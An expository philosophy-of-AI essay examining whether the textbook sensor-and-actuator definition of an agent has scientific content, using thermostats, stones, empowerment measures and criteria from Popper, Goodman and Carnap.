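# Whether Defining an Agent by Its Sensors and Actuators Gives the Term Scientific Content

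## The textbook definition and what its authors claimed for it

In artificial intelligence, "agent" is the general term for a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The best-known definition requires little more than that. If nearly everything senses and acts, what do we learn when something is called an agent?

The definition comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that first appeared in 1995. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as using effectors to act on it (Russell and Norvig, 1995). A person has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands, legs and a mouth for effectors. A robot has cameras and range finders for sensors, and motors for effectors. The third and fourth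 (2020) editions keep the sentence but use "actuators" instead of "effectors". More than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first edition, according to the preface to the second.

### The vocabulary, and a world of two squares

A percept is what a system's sensors take in at one moment. The percept sequence is everything they have taken in so far. An agent's action can depend on that whole sequence and on the knowledge that its designer built in, but never on anything it has not perceived. It follows that one can describe any agent from outside with a table that has every possible percept sequence on the left and the resulting action on the right. Russell and Norvig call this mapping the agent function. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides adapted from the book, gives it in symbols:

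f: P* → A

P is the set of possible percepts, P* is the set of all finite sequences of those percepts, and A is the set of actions. If the system chooses actions partly at random, an experimenter has to try each sequence many times and record how often each action follows.

The book's standing example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each either clean or dirty. The cleaner's percept is the square it is on and whether there is dirt there. It can move right, move left, suck, or do nothing. One simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. The third edition's version of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, tabulates part of this function, and six of its rows come to this:

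| What the cleaner has perceived so far | What it does |
|---|---|
| Square A, clean | Moves right |
| Square A, dirty | Sucks |
| Square B, clean | Moves left |
| Square B, dirty | Sucks |
| Square A, clean; then square A, still clean | Moves right |
| Square A, clean; then square A, now dirty | Sucks |

The last two rows list percept sequences that cannot arise as long as the cleaner's moves succeed. A cleaner that finds A clean moves right, so its next percept should come from B. The table must still include these rows because the agent function assigns an action to every possible percept sequence.

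The table also grows very fast. With four possible percepts there are about 1.4 million sequences of ten steps or fewer, and with no limit on length the table is infinite. Yet three lines of code produce the same behaviour. This is why Russell and Norvig separate the agent function, which is a mathematical description, from the agent program, which is a concrete implementation running in some physical system. In 1995 they illustrated the difference with the square-root key of a calculator. The agent function is a long table pairing each number x with its root. The program is Newton's method, which starts with the guess z = 1 and repeatedly replaces z by z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² is close enough to x. A device that looked up the answers in a stored table would have the same agent function but a quite different program. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table would have about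 35¹⁰⁰ entries, too many for anyone to build.

They also hold that whoever has specified the agent function has said "more or less everything there is to say about the agent". This makes agency a matter of behaviour and leaves the system's internal workings out of the definition. Anyone who thinks that an agent must have goals of its own, or must keep itself going, will want to contest it.

### Agent, rational agent, autonomous agent

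The definition doesn't require an agent to be good at anything. One can fill in the right-hand column of the table in any way, so a vacuum cleaner that moves between two dirty squares and never sucks is as much an agent as one that cleans them. A standard of competence comes in separately, with the notion of a rational agent, though critics often argue as though the definition included one.

Russell and Norvig judge an agent by a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states the environment goes through as the agent acts. In 1995 they wrote that "we as outside observers" set the standard of success. In the fourth edition they place the measure, at least initially, in the mind of the machine's designer or users, reasoning that machines have no desires of their own. They call an agent rational if, for each percept sequence, it selects the action expected to maximize the performance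 measure, given the evidence of that sequence and any built-in knowledge.

"Rational" describes a system together with a performance measure and a set of assumptions about the environment. In the two-square example, the assumptions are that the cleaner knows the layout but not where the dirt is, and that clean squares stay clean. If it runs for 1,000 steps and earns a point per step for each clean square, the simple cleaner is rational, since no other agent can expect to do better. If it also loses a point for every move, it is no longer rational, even though the machine and its agent function are the same. It keeps moving after both squares are clean, earning two points a step and losing one, so it ends with roughly 1,000 points. A cleaner that stopped at that point would end with nearly 2,000. If anyone may pick any measure, the rationality condition might not exclude anything.

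An agent can be rational in this sense and still fail. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling off an airliner. He acted rationally, because nothing he had perceived gave him reason to expect the door.

The third notion is autonomy. The authors say a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own percepts. In a footnote, they set aside the ordinary technical sense, in which an autonomous vehicle is one that no human is controlling from moment to moment. One of their examples of a lack of autonomy is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle goes through the motions of plugging the nest anyway. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there, and the beetle cannot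 correct it.

The 1995 text is not quite consistent about autonomy. It first says that an agent lacks autonomy if it acts wholly on built-in knowledge and need not attend to its percepts. A few pages later it denies any autonomy to an agent that looks up its percept sequence in a finished table, even though that agent attends to every percept it has ever had. The table agent lacks any way for experience to change the rule it follows. The fourth edition comes closer to capturing this lack when it contrasts the designer's knowledge with the agent's "own percepts and learning processes", where the third edition had only the percepts. On the later wording, the simple vacuum cleaner has little or no autonomy because, although it responds to dirt, its rule does not change with experience.

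Being an agent, being rational and being autonomous are therefore three different things. The cleaner that never sucks is an agent but, on any sensible measure of cleanliness, not a rational one. The shuttling cleaner is rational under the first set of assumptions but not autonomous. Russell and Norvig say that a rational agent should be autonomous, because it ought to learn what it can to make up for gaps and mistakes in what its designer knew. They make an exception for environments that are completely known in advance, where an agent need not learn and "simply acts correctly".

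Critics have some excuse for mixing these up. In the opening chapter of the second edition, Russell and Norvig write that an agent is "just something that acts", then add that people expect computer agents, unlike mere "programs", to operate under autonomous control, perceive their environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change and be able to take on another's goals. This is a much narrower notion, and a reader who meets it first could easily assume that the formal definition includes all these conditions, when it requires only perceiving and acting.

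### The clock, the calculator and the disclaimer

The authors saw how broad their definition was. They call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" in the first, third and fourth editions, and deny that it divides everything into agents and non-agents. The examples around this sentence have changed in an important way.

Russell and Norvig's 1995 example is a clock, which they say one can think of as either an inanimate object or a simple agent. As an agent, it nearly always does the right thing, which is to move its hands in the proper fashion. They call it "a kind of degenerate agent" because its percept sequence is empty, so its action should stay the same whatever happens outside. However, if its owner takes it from California to Australia, it ought to set itself back by six hours. Nobody gets upset when it fails to, since it is acting rationally for something that cannot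 perceive. If the manufacturer had known about the trip and built in a mechanism to move the hands by six hours at the right moment, the clock would behave successfully, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer. Russell and Norvig use this last case to introduce autonomy.

The clock fits the formalism only if the person describing it chooses how to make it fit. With no percepts, P* contains only the empty sequence, so the agent function can assign only one action. That is enough if the action is "advance the hands", repeated forever. If the actions are "show 3:15" and "show 3:16", the describer has to give the clock a blank percept at every tick, so that the length of the sequence determines the time shown. Either repair is easy, but nothing in the clock favours one over the other.

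In the third edition, a hand-held calculator replaces the clock. One could view it as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given the percept sequence "2 + 2 =", "but such an analysis would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". In 1995, a calculator's square-root key had served as an example of "a very simple agent". The two passages are compatible, since a calculator may illustrate agent functions well even if the theory of agents adds nothing to what people know about calculators. But the later passage gives a reason to decline the agent description, which is that it does not help, whereas the clock passage left both views open and gave no reason to prefer either.

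Russell and Norvig's definition is mostly a tool for design. The first step in their method for building an agent is to specify its performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. For an oil-refinery controller in the 1995 edition, the percepts are temperature and pressure readings, the actions are opening and closing valves and adjusting the temperature, and the goals are purity, yield and safety. The same four headings apply to a taxi, a medical diagnosis program or a language tutor. They also let Russell and Norvig treat rule systems, planners and neural networks as different ways of representing one kind of function. A definition that excluded simple systems would be less useful for design. Russell and Norvig distinguish artificial intelligence from the rest of engineering by degree. In their account, engineers of all kinds design artifacts that interact with the world, and artificial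 intelligence works at the end of the range where the artifacts have significant computational resources and the task requires nontrivial decisions.

This is a fair answer to critics who think the definition was meant to sort the world into agents and non-agents, but it explains less fully when to use the tool. The chapter's rough standard is whether an agent description would "aid our understanding", but it gives no way to measure that aid and no argument against a reader who finds the agent description of a calculator illuminating.

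The definition also depends on the words "can be viewed as". If it said that an agent *perceives* its environment through sensors, we would have to examine stones to find out whether a stone is an agent. As written, the condition concerns the descriptions that people can give, and such descriptions are very easy to give. Read strictly, the phrase makes "agent" apply to close to everything. Read loosely, it invites people to describe a system as an agent when doing so is useful, and "agent" then stands for a relation between a system and the person studying it. The calculator passage fits the loose reading better, because Russell and Norvig never deny there that the calculator is an agent and only doubt that calling it one is useful. The environment also depends on the observer. They write in the fourth edition that it could be the entire universe, but that in practice it is the part whose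 state the designer cares about.

Another textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an agent in its section *Agents* only as something that acts in an environment, and accepts the wind, gravity and a lamp as examples. It separates purposive agents, which have preferences, from the rest, which it groups together as "nature". The observer chooses whether to treat an agent as purposive, a modelling assumption that may suit a dog in some applications and not in others. Because the definition doesn't require sensors, the wind can qualify without any, but calling something an agent conveys almost no information about it.

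The textbook definition requires an agent to have sensors, but this requirement is easily met. In *Introduction to Intelligent Agents*, Gini (2019) gives her students the definition alongside Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's objection that if input counts as sensing and output counts as acting, then every program is an agent.

### The hard cases, and how a thermostat works

Every proposal to narrow the definition should be tested on the same examples. The table below lists nine, ranging from things that hardly anyone would call an agent to one that everyone would, and shows what would most naturally count as sensing and acting for each.

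| Case | What would count as sensing | What would count as acting |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | Being warmed, pushed or struck | Warming the air, rolling, pressing on the ground |
| Clock | Nothing, or the passing of each tick | Moving its hands |
| Calculator | Key presses | Displaying a number |
| Light switch | The push of a finger | Closing or opening a circuit |
| Payroll program | Reading hours worked and rates of pay | Printing payslips, issuing payments |
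| Thermostat | The temperature at the device | Switching a heater on or off |
| Bacterium | Chemicals binding to receptors on its surface | Swimming on or tumbling to a new direction |
| Chess program | The opponent's move | Its own move |
| Person | Sight, hearing, touch and the other senses | Moving, speaking, handling things |

The thermostat will need the most attention because writers on agency have used it more than any other simple device, and Roli lists it as an agent alongside humans and robots. Older mechanical thermostats contain a strip of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, which makes the strip bend. In a cold room, the strip touches an electrical contact and completes the circuit that runs the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends until it breaks the circuit. The heater then stops, the room cools, and the strip straightens until it touches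 the contact again. Turning the dial changes how far the strip must bend to break the circuit, which sets the temperature around which the room will settle.

If the heater came on and went off at exactly the same temperature, it would switch back and forth continually, so manufacturers leave a gap. For example, the heater might come on when the temperature falls to 19 degrees and go off when it rises to 21. At 20 degrees, the heater is then on if the room has warmed from 18 and off if it has cooled from 22. In the textbook's terms, the current percept does not fix the action, so the agent function has to take in some of the percept sequence. The thermostat keeps no record of past temperatures, but the position of its switch shows which limit was reached last, and that is the only fact about the past that affects the action.

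The thermostat's strip responds only to its own temperature. A candle held under it will turn the heater off while the rest of the room gets cold. If the heater breaks down, the thermostat keeps the circuit closed indefinitely and cannot detect that no heat is being produced. It is still an agent by the textbook's definition. Whether it is a rational one depends on its owner's performance measure and on how often something like a candle heats the strip. It has no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, because no sequence of temperatures will change its switching rule.

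## Whether every program, or a stone, counts as an agent

When programmers began calling some of their software "agents", others asked how an agent differed from any other program. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected the definitions then in use and tried several of them on a payroll program. Some did not clearly exclude it. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that theirs had too.

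Their argument against the textbook definition is that it uses the words "environment", "perceiving" and "acting" without restricting them. Suppose that a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and takes its output, that receiving input is sensing, and that producing output is acting. Any program that takes input and gives output then senses its environment and acts on it, so every program is an agent. A program with no input, such as one that prints the first thousand prime numbers, needs the same small repair as the clock, a blank percept.

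Franklin and Graesser quote the textbook's disclaimer and agree that concepts about the real world have fuzzy edges. They object only that every program meets the definition, so anyone who wants to contrast agents with programs has to restrict what counts as an environment, sensing or acting.

### A stone's agent function

The argument applies equally to things that are not programs, such as a stone lying in the open. The stone's environment is the air around it, and heat passes in and out through its surface. The surface has to serve as both sensor and actuator, but the definition doesn't require these to be separate parts.

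To write the stone's agent function, suppose that in each hour its temperature moves halfway towards that of the air. If T is the stone's temperature at the start of an hour and a is the air temperature during that hour, then

new T = T + ½(a − T)

heat given off = ½(T − a)

where one unit of heat is the amount that changes the stone's temperature by one degree. The percepts are air temperatures and the actions are amounts of heat given off or taken in. For a stone that starts at 20 degrees, part of the table looks like this:

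| Air temperatures so far | What the stone does in the latest hour |
|---|---|
| 10 | Gives off 5 units |
| 30 | Takes in 5 units |
| 10, then 10 | Gives off 2.5 units |
| 30, then 10 | Gives off 7.5 units |
| 10, then 30 | Takes in 7.5 units |
| 30, then 30 | Takes in 2.5 units |

The latest percept is the same in the third and fourth rows, but the stone gives off three times as much heat if the previous hour was hot. Its action depends on every air temperature it has been exposed to, although each one's influence halves every hour. The stone's agent function is, if anything, more complicated than that of the textbook's simple vacuum cleaner, which responds only to its current percept.

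One can define sensors and actuators for any two things that affect each other. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, describe a general procedure. They take two interacting processes and call one the agent's memory and the other its environment. They group environment states that have exactly the same effect on what the memory does next, and each group is one percept. They group memory states by their effect on the environment in the same way, and each group is one action. They state a theorem that adding these percepts and actions to the model leaves all the probabilities of the original two processes unchanged. The sensors and actuators only make explicit an interaction that was already there, so Biehl and Polani treat the procedure as a starting point and expect further requirements to pick out the processes that really are agents.

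The definition excludes some things, such as the number 7, because nothing happens to it and it changes nothing. It also excludes a perfectly closed system, since nothing crosses its boundary. The only real example of such a system may be the universe as a whole, as even a sealed flask slowly exchanges heat with the room. In *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents*, Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic (2009) review several narrower definitions but keep the textbook one. They mention an earlier classification that included "no perception agents", completely isolated from their environment, and note that such agents do not fit Russell and Norvig's definition. They do accept the head of a Turing machine, an abstract device that reads symbols from a tape and writes others, so they don't exclude something merely for being abstract.

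Even these exclusions are not firm. In 1995 Russell and Norvig accepted a clock with no percepts as a degenerate agent. Franklin and Graesser also point out that something "can be viewed as" sensing and acting as long as there is some environment in which it would do so. A robot in a perfectly insulated box would then still be an agent, because it would sense and act if someone took it out. The definition firmly excludes only a small set of things that nobody studying robots or animals was likely to call agents anyway.

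### Acting over time, with an agenda

Franklin and Graesser propose a narrower definition, under which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. By "autonomous" they mean that nobody else has to feed the system its input or interpret and use its output. Russell and Norvig's sense of the word instead concerns how far a system relies on its designer's knowledge.

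They also make agency depend on the environment a system is actually in. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark, but becomes one when somebody turns on a lamp.

The payroll program fails their definition in two ways. Its output does not normally affect what it senses later, since printing this month's payslips doesn't change next month's hours. It also runs once and then, in their words, "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. Similarly, they say a spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might well be.

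Franklin and Graesser say that one or both of these conditions exclude most ordinary programs "regardless of how we stretch to define a suitable environment". This is too strong. Many payroll programs store a running total of each employee's earnings for the tax year and read it back the next month. If the file with the totals is part of the environment, the program's output affects its later input. The output also affects later input if an underpaid employee complains and a clerk corrects the record. An engineer could make the program run continually by leaving it on and having it check the date every minute. Franklin and Graesser see this difficulty in someone else's definition, when they ask whether a payroll program would count as independent if it "called itself on a certain day of the month". The program's calculations could be the same in all these cases, so whether it meets the conditions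 depends on how someone has installed it and on what the observer counts as outside it.

The table below applies the two conditions to all nine hard cases.

| Case | Does it act over time? | Does what it does affect what it senses later? |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | Yes | Yes, if it warms the air around it |
| Clock | Yes | No, since it senses nothing outside itself |
| Calculator | Only while someone is using it | Only through a user who reads the display and presses more keys |
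| Light switch | It holds its position between presses | Only through a person who sees the light and stops pressing |
| Payroll program | No, it runs when called | Not normally |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, through the heater and the air |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, because it swims to places with different chemicals |
| Chess program | For as long as the game lasts | Only through an opponent who replies to its moves |
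| Person | Yes | Yes |

The chess program is hard to classify because its moves affect its later input only through a human opponent. If an effect through a person counts as feedback, the calculator and the light switch also have feedback. If it doesn't, the chess program, like the payroll program, is not an agent. Requiring that nobody else feed the system its input doesn't resolve this, because the opponent could be seen either as someone feeding the program or as part of its environment.

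Franklin and Graesser count both thermostats and bacteria as agents. They place the thermostat at the low end of agency, with one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure". They treat such results as a risk of proposing any definition, and say their class of agents is "too large to be useful as is". They expect researchers to add further requirements for particular purposes.

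They don't discuss the stone. Suppose someone puts a stone at 40 degrees into a small closed box of air at 20 degrees. The stone warms the air, and as the air warms, the stone loses heat more slowly, until both are close to 40 degrees. The stone is part of its environment, and it takes in heat from that environment and gives heat to it over time. The heat it gives off changes the temperature it meets next. Nobody has to feed it input or interpret its output. It meets the feedback condition more clearly than the payroll program does.

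Although "so as to" suggests a purpose, Franklin and Graesser explain this part of their definition in causal terms, requiring only that a system's current actions may affect its later sensing. The stone therefore can't be excluded on the ground that it doesn't give off heat in order to affect what it senses. Only the words "its own agenda" bring in purpose and exclude the stone, and Franklin and Graesser never define them in their 1996 paper. They write only that animals satisfy drives that evolved and that software pursues goals that some other agent designed into it.

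Franklin (1997) says in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* that every agent needs a built-in or evolved source of motivation, which he calls a drive, and that drives give rise to more specific goals. A thermostat has a single drive, to keep the temperature within a range. Franklin adds that this drive is hardwired into the mechanism, and that his statement of such a drive "describes a straightforward causal mechanism within the agent". By that standard, it is hard to see why the stone doesn't have a drive to reach the temperature of its surroundings, since this too describes a straightforward causal mechanism.

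Someone designed the thermostat for a purpose and nobody designed the stone, but a stone can also have a purpose. People used to heat stones to warm their beds, and a stone in a bed cools by exactly the same physics as one in a field. Franklin would probably call the bed stone an instrument, like a hammer, which he says does not act because the carpenter acts with it. He says the same of a car and its driver, and of a payroll program and its user. But a householder also uses a thermostat to keep warm, and Franklin says that the thermostat acts.

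His account of action doesn't explain the difference. He says an action changes the state of an environment, but that some changes, like the motion of a planet, don't result from actions. He then says only autonomous agents produce actions. Since he defines an autonomous agent partly as something that acts on its environment, we have to know which things are agents before we can tell which changes are actions.

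If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heater for longer and brings the room back towards the set temperature, while the stone settles at the room's new temperature. Franklin and Graesser may well have had this difference in mind. But they would have to state and defend responding to a disturbance in this way as a further condition, because "own agenda" doesn't include it.

### Measuring influence in bits

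A more exact way to tighten "act" is to ask how much a system's actions affect what it later senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of this in *Empowerment*. They wanted a general measure of how good a situation is for an animal or robot, not a definition of an agent. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that having more moves available usually helps.

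Counting actions would be too crude, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from information theory, which studies how much a received signal can tell someone about the signal sent. They treat the action as the signal sent and a later sensor reading as the signal received. The average information that the reading carries about the action, called mutual information, is

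I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here p(a) is how often the system takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability of sensor reading s after that action, p(s) is the overall probability of that reading, and the sum runs over every pair of action and reading. Empowerment is the largest value of the sum over all choices of p(a), which information theorists call the capacity of the channel.

Suppose a heater has two settings, on and off, and a thermometer later reads "warm" or "cold". If the thermometer is never wrong, its readings carry the most information about the settings when each setting is used half the time. Each reading then has an overall probability of ½ and identifies the setting with certainty. The two possible pairs of setting and reading each contribute ½ × log₂ 2 = ½ bit, so the empowerment is 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely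 answers.

Suppose the thermometer gives the wrong reading 10% of the time. The correct readings contribute 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.76, and the wrong ones contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −0.23. The total is about 0.53 bits. If the thermometer is wrong half the time, its readings give no information about the setting and the empowerment is zero. If it is wrong every time, the empowerment is 1 bit again, because the setting is always the opposite of the reading.

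For a payroll program whose output never reaches its input, the probability of each reading is the same whatever the program has printed. Each ratio in the formula is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and the empowerment is 0 bits. This result matches Franklin and Graesser's judgment of the program, as does the result for their camera robot in the dark, which cannot see any effect of its movements.

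In *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, Salge, Glackin and Polani show that without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings a system can bring about. In one of their examples, a simulated agent in a maze senses its position and can move in four directions or stay put. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner with walls on two sides, the same five actions lead to only three squares, and its empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits.

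This improves on the phrase "acting on the environment", because people who agree on the channel can calculate the same number. But they must first agree on what the system's actions are. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives an upper limit for empowerment, the number of time steps multiplied by the logarithm of the number of available actions. The limit is zero for a system with one action, because log₂ 1 = 0. If the stone's only action is giving off heat as physics dictates, it has no empowerment.

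How many actions a stone has depends on what we count as an action. Salge and colleagues define the channel by intervention, meaning that an experimenter sets the action and observes what follows. An experimenter can heat a stone to 60 degrees or leave it at 20, then measure the air temperature at its surface a few minutes later. If we call these two temperatures the stone's actions, its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as the heater's. Biehl and Polani's grouping procedure gives a similar result, because each temperature of the stone affects the air differently and so counts as an action.

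The thermostat cannot choose the position of its switch any more than the stone can choose its temperature, because the bending of the metal strip sets the switch. Klyubin and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions, and Salge and colleagues likewise assume that the controller is free to act, whatever strategy it really follows. The calculation therefore ignores how a thermostat or a person actually behaves. The vacuum cleaner that never sucks up dirt has the same empowerment as one that cleans properly if both have the same sensors and available actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explicitly treats empowerment as a property of the body and its surroundings, not a score for a particular controller.

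In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) shows that a system's measured empowerment depends on which variables are labelled as its actions. He first simulated a system that keeps changing but has only one action, and calculated its empowerment as 0 bits over one, two and three steps. He then took a system whose actions have no effect and whose next state is set by an outside schedule. Its empowerment is also 0 bits if the schedule is treated as part of the surroundings, but 1 bit if the schedule is mislabelled as the system's action. Tsiokos rightly warns against seeing control where there is none, but he knew which label was correct because he built the system. Nobody has specified the correct labels for a stone or a thermostat, and they can't be derived from the formula.

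Empowerment also depends on which variable the observer measures at the other end of the channel. Klyubin and colleagues use the system's own sensors, so an action whose results the system never senses adds nothing. A person who could make one neuron in their own brain fire, but never noticed any result, would have no empowerment through that neuron. Tsiokos measures the effect on a variable outside the system. By his measure, a payroll program that could issue different payments would score well above zero, since employees' bank balances would differ. The observer must also decide how long to wait and how fine a difference to count. A heater that warms a room by 0.3 degrees in ten minutes has an empowerment of 1 bit if the thermometer can reliably detect that change, and 0 bits if it can't.

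Biehl and Polani try to find actions without assuming a free controller. They study systems in which every part changes according to fixed rules, which may include some randomness. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Nothing inside such a system can make anything happen beyond what the rules produce. They therefore say that a pattern acts at one moment if a different pattern could have been in the same place, in the same surroundings, and still have been different at the next moment. No one could then have predicted from the surroundings alone which would follow. This fits their observation that people don't use the word "action" for well-understood, predictable events such as sunrises.

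A stone may still meet Biehl and Polani's definition, because a stone with a warm interior and one with a cool interior could lie in identical air and differ a moment later. The result depends on whether both stones count as entities, and Biehl and Polani leave the choice of entities largely open. They acknowledge that their definition would also admit purely random events, and they rely on the choice of entities, or on a notion of goal-directedness that they have not yet defined, to exclude these.

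### Perceiving and merely registering

A stricter reading of "perceiving" also excludes the stone. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that perception is a distinct kind of psychological state, and that most sensitivity to the environment is not perception. He makes this argument in his lecture "Origins of Perception", which Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese in *Tradução do original "Origins of Perception"*.

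Burge calls the simpler kind of sensitivity "information registration". A state registers information about something if the two are statistically correlated, perhaps because one causes the other or because the correlation serves a biological function. Plants register light, single-celled paramecia register chemicals, and water pumps register the level of a liquid. Likewise, the thermostat's metal strip and the stone register temperature.

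A perceptual state, by contrast, can be accurate or inaccurate, and Burge holds that this is part of its nature. He grants that one can treat almost anything as if it were accurate or inaccurate. One could say, for example, that a planet's orbital state represents its normal path around the Sun more or less accurately. But astronomers can explain the orbit without mentioning accuracy, whereas vision scientists have to explain when people see things correctly and when they suffer illusions. So for Burge, a state counts as perceptual only if a science needs to describe it that way. Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as" sets a much lower standard, since it requires only that somebody can describe the state that way.

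He also denies that usefulness to an organism can substitute for accuracy. Performing a biological function well is a practical matter of fitness for survival, and an organism could in principle do well with states that were always inaccurate. If he is right, registration does not count as perception just because it helps the organism survive.

A sense organ responds only to what reaches it, and the same pattern of light on the retina could come from a small object nearby or a large one far away. To perceive the object, a visual system must get from the light to a state that is about the object. In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge calls perception "a sensory capacity for objectified representation", meaning that a perceptual state is about something in the world beyond the stimulation.

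The mark of this capacity is perceptual constancy, the ability to represent a feature of the world as the same while the stimulation from it changes. A white page looks white both in sunlight and under a yellowish lamp, although the light reaching the eye is different. Burge, in *Perception* (2014), says that the simplest animals known to have perceptual constancies are certain arthropods, a group that includes insects and spiders. He cites evidence that bumblebees achieve some colour constancy in the retina, with almost no further processing, so the ability need not involve much thought.

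A thermostat lacks this, since its strip bends the same way for a candle as for a warm room. A stone lacks it for the same reason. This is the first condition to exclude the stone without relying on an undefined agenda or on someone's list of the stone's actions.

Burge's criterion still faces hard cases. Many cameras adjust their colours automatically so that white paper comes out white under different lamps. This looks like constancy, yet few people would say that the camera perceives the paper. Burge could reply that correcting for the light is not enough, and that accuracy must play an essential part in explaining the state. But engineers judge and explain these corrections by how accurately they recover the colour of a surface, so he would need to say why their explanations differ from those of vision scientists.

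The more serious objection is that requiring perception in this sense would exclude most simple robots and organisms. The bacterium, which responds to chemicals that touch its surface, would not count as an agent, and neither would plants or paramecia. The requirement would also exclude a robot that turns when its bumper touches a wall, and a chess program that receives its opponent's moves as typed symbols, however well it played. Burge can accept this, because he offers constancy as a sign of where mind begins, not as a test of agency. Someone who wants a definition for artificial intelligence would find it much harder to accept, since on Burge's account even Russell and Norvig's oil-refinery controller would only register its temperature and pressure readings.

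## What it means for a definition to have scientific content

Russell and Norvig's textbook definition of "agent" is a choice about how to use the word, so it is neither true nor false, unlike a dictionary entry, which is false if it misreports how people use a word. Checking whether the definition is true therefore cannot settle a dispute over whether a refinery controller is an agent. Astronomers made a similar choice in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. They decided which bodies to group together without discovering anything new about Pluto, and the decision was good or bad depending on what they could then say about the group. Likewise, if a definition has scientific content, that content must lie in what people can say with the term. There are at least four ways to test for this, and a term can do well on one and badly on another.

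### Exclusion

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must exclude something. In *Science* (1957), he traces this view to his doubts about the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could say that the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour the theory would not fit.

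Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the Sun bends starlight passing close to it. Stars photographed near the Sun during an eclipse should therefore appear slightly further from it than their positions in a night photograph would suggest. If astronomers had found no shift, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is".

He was writing about theories, but we can also ask how much a sentence of the form "this is an F" rules out. Every circle is an ellipse, and every ellipse is a closed curve. An astronomer who says a planet's orbit is a circle rules out more possibilities than one who says it is an ellipse, and calling it a closed curve rules out even fewer. A wider term gives less information about the thing it describes.

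A law excludes more when its subject is a wider term. "All heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in ellipses" excludes more than "all planets move in ellipses", because an observation of a moon or a comet could also refute it. So although the breadth of "agent" makes "this is an agent" uninformative, it would make "all agents do X" a very strong claim, if there were such a law.

It is also very easy to write a definition that excludes most things. "Object weighing between 3.1 and 3.2 kilograms" applies to hardly anything, yet nobody would build a science on it. Popper did not think that being irrefutable made a theory meaningless or unimportant. He believed that nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths, and gave the example of Empedocles' ancient account of evolution by trial and error.

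### Generalizations

The second test is whether the things a term groups together have more in common than the definition requires. Copper passes this test because an experimenter who finds that a few pieces conduct electricity and melt at about 1,085 degrees Celsius can expect the same of the next piece. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill gave white things as an example of a group that fails. They share little besides their whiteness, so the fact that snow melts is no reason to expect that chalk will.

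The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if the cases examined so far give us reason to expect the same of new ones. He invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to say what makes a predicate projectible. Something is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds first examined after it to be green, not grue.

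Quine (1969) gives what he calls the intuitive answer, that two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones would be if only one of the grue pair were green. Green emeralds are a kind, and a projectible predicate is "true of all and only the things of a kind". But he admits that the general notion of similarity, or of a kind, has dubious scientific standing, though it is basic to our thinking.

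The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains that a natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests and actions. Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues for treating many social kinds on the same model, along with kinds whose members share a cluster of properties, where reference to them is important in explanation or induction. If Boyd is right, "agent" can have scientific content even though people made some agents, such as robots and programs, as long as learning about some agents tells us about the others.

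### Fruitfulness

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one "explication". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists his four criteria for the new concept, all of which are matters of degree. It should be more exact than the old concept, but similar enough to take over the uses that matter. It should also be fruitful, for example by helping scientists state laws or connect their subject with theories that already work. If several candidates do equally well on these three criteria, the simplest is best.

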